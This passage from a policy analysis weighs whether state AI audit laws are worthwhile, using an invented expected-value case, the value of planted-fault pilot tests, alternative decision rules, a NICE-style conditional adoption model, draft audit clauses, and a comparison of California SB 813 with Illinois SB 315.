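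Evidence of danger affects the calculation through *N*. If the official concluded from the incidents of 2026 that each developer's yearly risk was 20% instead of 10%, the break-even figure at 36% would halve to about $1.0 billion. Amodei is right that a greater danger justifies a less certain remedy, as long as the greater danger doesn't change the remedy's chance of working.

### Adding a safeguard or trading one away

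The calculation so far assumes that audits come on top of everything else that protects the public. Legislators might instead accept audits in exchange for something, such as weaker liability or fewer government inspectors. Suppose, in the invented case, that this raises the number of serious incidents by 5% if the audits don't work, from 0.5 a year to 0.525. If they do work, they make up for the lost safeguard and still reduce incidents by 13.4%. The expected number of incidents prevented at 36% is now

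(0.364 × 0.067) − (0.636 × 0.025) ≈ 0.0085 a year

and the break-even figure is $50 million ÷ 0.0085, or about $5.9 billion. A 5% rise sounds small, but it nearly triples the harm that an incident must do to justify the audits.

| Chance that audits work | How an official might arrive at it | Break-even harm if audits are an extra layer | Break-even harm if they replace a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
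| 13% | Started at 10%, read the reports | $5.8 billion | None |
| 18% | Started at 30%, read the reports, saw auditors fail the pilot | $4.2 billion | None |
| 36% | Started at 30%, read the reports | $2.0 billion | $5.9 billion |
| 57% | Started at 50%, read the reports | $1.3 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 67% | Started at 30%, read the reports, saw auditors pass the pilot | $1.1 billion | $1.4 billion |

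"None" means that the trade would increase the expected number of incidents, so it couldn't be worthwhile however harmful an incident was. This happens whenever the chance that audits work is below about 27%. Even then, an extra layer of audits could be worthwhile if incidents were harmful enough.

A state needs less evidence to add audits than to trade another protection for them. Audits that fail waste money in both cases, but if they replaced another protection, they also leave people in more danger. The two break-even figures get closer as the evidence improves, and at 67% they are fairly close.

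By this test, the FRONTIER Act as introduced in Congress was partly a trade, because it combined federal audits with a ban on new state obligations for developers. SB 813 is much closer to an extra layer. The enacted text drops the early draft's presumption in favour of certified developers, but it makes an audit done to an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. If they often do, victims will have given up something in exchange for the audits. BSA fears instead that courts will count the absence of an audit against a company.

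Audits may not remain an extra layer even if the other laws are left alone. A developer could shrink its own safety team because it expects an audit, or a regulator could send its inspectors elsewhere. If such changes raised incidents by 5% when audits failed, the right-hand column would apply even though no legislator had agreed to a trade.

### What a pilot is worth

The official could also pay for better evidence before deciding. Suppose a serious incident in the invented case does $1.5 billion of harm. Audits that work then prevent about $101 million of harm a year and cost $50 million, for a net gain of about $51 million. If the audits don't work, the $50 million is wasted.

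At 36%, adopting the audits has an expected loss of about $13 million a year, so the state should decline. Now suppose that it first runs the pilot with planted faults, which auditors have a 70% chance of passing if audits work and a 20% chance if they don't. They will pass with probability

(0.364 × 0.70) + (0.636 × 0.20) ≈ 38%

A pass raises the chance that audits work to 67%, and adopting them then has an expected gain of about $17.2 million a year. If the pilot fails, the state declines to adopt audits, as it would have done without the pilot. The pilot is therefore worth 0.38 × $17.2 million, or about $6.6 million for each year the scheme would run. Over ten years that comes to $66 million, before any discount for the delay. A study that revealed for certain whether audits work would be worth about $18.5 million a year, so no study of this question is worth more than that.

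A pilot has value only if its result could change the decision, which here means an incident must cause between $1.1 billion and $4.2 billion of harm. Below that range, even a pass would not justify the audits. Above it, the state should adopt them even after a failure, because an 18% chance of preventing such damage would be worth $50 million a year. The pilot is worth most, about $16 million a year, at the break-even figure of $2.0 billion, where the official would otherwise have no reason to prefer either choice.

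The pilot's value also depends heavily on how well it separates good audits from useless ones. If useless audits had a 50% chance of passing, perhaps because the auditors are skilled but developers ignore them, a pass would raise the official's estimate only to 44%. At $1.5 billion per incident, the state would need an estimate of about 50% to accept, so it would decline whatever the result, and the pilot would be worth nothing. A pilot that also tracked whether developers repaired the faults could be worth far more than one that tested only the auditors.

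AI also changes quickly, so the pilot's results may go out of date. If that happened after two years, the pilot would be worth about $13 million instead of $66 million. This favours testing abilities that auditors will need for any model over how well they handle the quirks of one.

### When the decision rules disagree

All these calculations use expected value, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, adding up the results, and picking the option with the highest total. The 36% comes from invented probabilities, and a real official's figure would also rest partly on guesswork. Other decision rules depend less on such guesses.

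Minimax regret is a decision rule that doesn't require probabilities. An option's regret is the difference between its outcome and the outcome the best option would have had, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If an incident costs $1.5 billion, a state's largest regret from adopting audits is the $50 million it spends if they prove useless, and its largest regret from declining them is the $51 million net gain it misses if they prove useful. Minimax regret therefore favours adoption very narrowly, whereas expected value favours declining if the audits have a 36% chance of being useful.

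Under a precautionary rule, the state acts against a severe harm before it has proof. One simple version, among many, is to accept a measure that might reduce incidents unless it could also increase them. Under that version, the state would accept audits added to existing safeguards but not audits offered in exchange for relaxing those safeguards.

| Invented case, with a 36% chance that audits work | Expected value | Minimax regret | Precaution |
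|---|---|---|---|
| Extra layer, $1 billion per incident | Decline | Decline | Adopt |
| Extra layer, $1.5 billion | Decline | Adopt, narrowly | Adopt |
| Extra layer, $3 billion | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| Trade, $3 billion | Decline | Adopt | Decline |
| Trade, $6 billion | Adopt, narrowly | Adopt | Decline |

Minimax regret can be an incautious rule. In the fourth row, it favours giving up a safeguard for audits that probably don't work, because it compares only the sizes of the two regrets. The result would be the same if the chance that audits work were 1%. The rule is therefore a poor guide when an official has even rough evidence about that probability, though it is a reasonable check when people can't agree on one.

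Precaution has the opposite fault, because it ignores cost. An official who followed this rule would spend $50 million a year to prevent incidents that did hardly any damage. The rule also gives no clear answer once people suspect that audits could do harm through false assurance, because opponents of audits can then invoke precaution against them, just as supporters invoke it against the AI models.

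A fourth approach is to prefer whichever option keeps later choices open, so that a state unsure whether audits work can start or stop them when it learns more. Waiting keeps choices open only if nothing terrible happens in the meantime, although people often treat this approach as an argument for waiting. The International AI Safety Report, which the Assembly committee quoted in 2025, warned that delay could "even make mitigation impossible" if AI's abilities leapt ahead. An unnecessary audit requirement is much easier to undo than a catastrophe, if the legislature has made the requirement easy to repeal.

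All three rules agree in the third row, so an official who believes those figures doesn't have to choose between the rules. Where they disagree, expected value seems the best starting point because it is the only one of the three that accounts for both cost and probability. But officials should calculate it with several probabilities, as in the earlier table, and be suspicious of any plan that works with only one of them.

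### Adopting audits on condition that evidence follows

Health services face this problem whenever the evidence for a promising treatment is weak. *Informing a decision framework for when NICE should recommend the use of health technologies...* (Claxton and colleagues, 2012) develops a method for such cases. NICE advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to pay for. Besides approving or rejecting a treatment outright, it can approve the treatment while research continues, or allow it only for patients who take part in research.

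Claxton and colleagues advise NICE to ask both whether a treatment seems good value on present evidence and whether researchers could still do the necessary study once every patient can get it. Patients who can have a drug for certain may refuse to join a trial in which they might get a placebo, so approval can prevent researchers from learning whether the drug works. NICE should also consider how much money the health service would spend at the start and be unable to recover if the approval were later reversed. Some uncertainty may also resolve with time, for example when a drug's patent is about to expire and its price will fall.

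In the invented case, decision-makers choose between the four policies below. The pilot takes one year, its result holds for the next four, and the figures exclude the pilot's cost.

| Policy over five years | Expected net gain at $1.5 billion per incident | Expected net gain at $3 billion per incident |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | $0 | $0 |
| Audits for all five years, no pilot | −$67 million | $117 million |
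| Pilot first, then audits if it succeeds | $26 million | $129 million |
| Audits at once, pilot in the first year, stop if it fails | $13 million | $152 million |

At $1.5 billion per incident, the state should test first. At $3 billion, it should start the audits at once and test them as it goes, because each year of waiting costs more than the audits do. In both columns, permanent audits without a test are worse than either policy that includes one. Conditional adoption is attractive mainly because an official who isn't sure about the harm can still be fairly sure that a scheme with a pilot is better than one without.

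If researchers can run the pilot only inside a working audit system, the third policy isn't available. Starting the audits is then worthwhile even at $1.5 billion, but only because the state can stop them. An unrecoverable set-up cost of more than $13 million would cancel the gain.

If audits were compulsory, there would be no unaudited developers that researchers could use for comparison. This matters less than the lack of an untreated group in a drug trial, because the most promising studies of audits randomise details such as which controls the auditor examines closely. A legislature can therefore require audits of every developer and still have those studies, if the law provides for them.

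Conditional schemes can go wrong when nobody enforces the condition. In 2002 the British government agreed to pay for several expensive multiple sclerosis drugs while researchers followed thousands of patients. The manufacturers were supposed to cut their prices if patients did worse than expected. The first published results showed that they had, but the scheme's advisers thought it too early to change any prices. James Raftery, a health economist, called the scheme a costly failure in *Multiple sclerosis risk sharing scheme* (2010). Later results, from more years of data, were more favourable to the drugs, so the advisers may have been right about the medicine, but the agreement was still weak because it let people decide afterwards whether the evidence counted.

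### Clauses for an audit law

A legislature that wanted to adopt audits on these terms could write clauses like the following.

1. The state agency draws each developer's auditor by lot from the qualified firms, and pays the firm from a fund to which all the developers contribute. A developer may object only because of a specific conflict of interest.
2. Before it qualifies, and at unannounced times afterwards, every audit firm examines systems in which an independent organiser has planted faults. The agency publishes each firm's detection rate and its rate of false alarms.
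3. The auditor sends its full findings to the developer and the agency on the same day. The agency records them in a common format, with the date and retest result of every repair, and lets approved researchers use them under secrecy rules.
4. Before the first audit, the agency publishes the measures by which it will judge the scheme and collects baseline data on them. It also states which results would lead it to recommend expanding, changing or ending the audits.
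5. The duty to undergo audits expires after five years unless the legislature renews it. An independent evaluator reports six months before that date. The duty continues for any developer that withheld data the evaluator needed.

The case for the first clause holds even if auditors are honest. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reported. METR takes no payment for its reviews, so pooled fees alone would not remove this pressure, but a lottery would reduce it. Developers may resist less than expected, since Anthropic's own June 2026 proposals include government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer.

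The second clause addresses BSA's complaint that a state might approve auditors with unproven methods. The agency could pay for the tests with a small charge on audits. California's expert panel has already suggested a surcharge on audit fees, though it would spend the money on public computing. In the invented case, a 5% surcharge would raise $2.5 million a year, well below what the pilot is worth at $1.5 billion per incident.

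Researchers need the third clause because a public summary rarely shows how long a fault went unfixed. But each additional person who reads an unredacted report might leak it. The agency could reduce this risk by removing technical details that researchers don't need. To find out whether developers act on audits, researchers usually need to know only how serious a fault was, when the auditor reported it and whether the system passed a later retest.

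If the agency commits to its measures in advance, neither supporters nor opponents can pick the ones that suit them after seeing the results. One suitable measure would be the share of controls that fail an independent test six months after the audit.

The expiry date in the fifth clause puts the burden of proof on supporters of audits at renewal. A legislature could instead put it on opponents by requiring a review without an expiry date. The better choice depends on the break-even sum. If an incident would probably do $10 billion of harm, an accidental lapse could be very costly, and the audits should continue by default. If the harm is nearer $1.5 billion, expiry is safer, because audit firms and officials will by then have an interest in keeping the scheme even if it is useless. The exception for withheld data is meant to stop a developer that wants the audits to end from withholding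 evidence until they expire.

### How the California and Illinois laws measure up

| Clause | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors | No. Audits are voluntary, and a company may pay the organisation that assesses it | No. Each developer retains its own auditor |
| Planted-fault tests | No. Applicants describe their expertise and methods | No. Auditors need appropriate expertise and follow accepted standards |
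| Shared findings | No. Yearly reports cover methods and funding | Mostly. The state gets the report and the public gets a redacted version |
| Measures fixed in advance | No | No. The auditor judges compliance and internal controls |
| Review date | No fixed date | No |

SB 813 forbids a verification organisation from accepting fees that depend on the result of its assessment. This rules out the crudest kind of pressure, but a company can still decline to hire the same organisation again, which is the pressure Saurous described.

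California legislators considered a better approach in June 2026, when their bill would have let a new state commission set up voluntary pilot programmes to test whether its standards were effective, and required it to review those standards at least once a year. The bill Newsom signed dropped the commission and both provisions. The enacted law instead requires the Government Operations Agency to review its criteria "regularly" in light of new laws, technology, industry standards and best practices, a list that omits evidence about whether audits reduce harm.

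The companion law, AB 1405, partly makes up for this. According to Mondaq, auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and each report must cover the audit's results, its limitations and the measures for correcting any deficiencies. A researcher in 2032 could learn a lot from those files if the auditors granted access or a later law required it.

The Illinois law comes closest on shared findings. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, each report must list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the auditor's methods and the kinds of information reviewed. That should let officials compare audits. But Cooley's account of the law includes no test of the auditors and no date for deciding whether the audits have been worthwhile. Illinois has in effect chosen permanent audits without a pilot, the policy that did worse than either form of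 testing in the invented case.

If the Legislature adopts California's November recommendations, the state would receive unredacted findings and auditors might be assigned, which would supply two of the missing pieces. The emergency services office would also have to investigate after every emergency shutdown and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News. Those investigations would produce useful evidence, but only about emergencies. In Congress, the discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have had a federal centre collect audit results and publish periodic summaries, which is a weaker form of the third clause.

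Some of this could happen without a new law. SB 813 lists what the Government Operations Agency must consider "at a minimum" when it decides who qualifies as a verification organisation, so the agency could probably add a planted-fault test to the criteria it must publish by 1 May 2027. Illinois requires its auditors to follow best practices, and if California's auditors were already taking such tests, auditors in Illinois would find it harder to argue that best practice excluded the tests.
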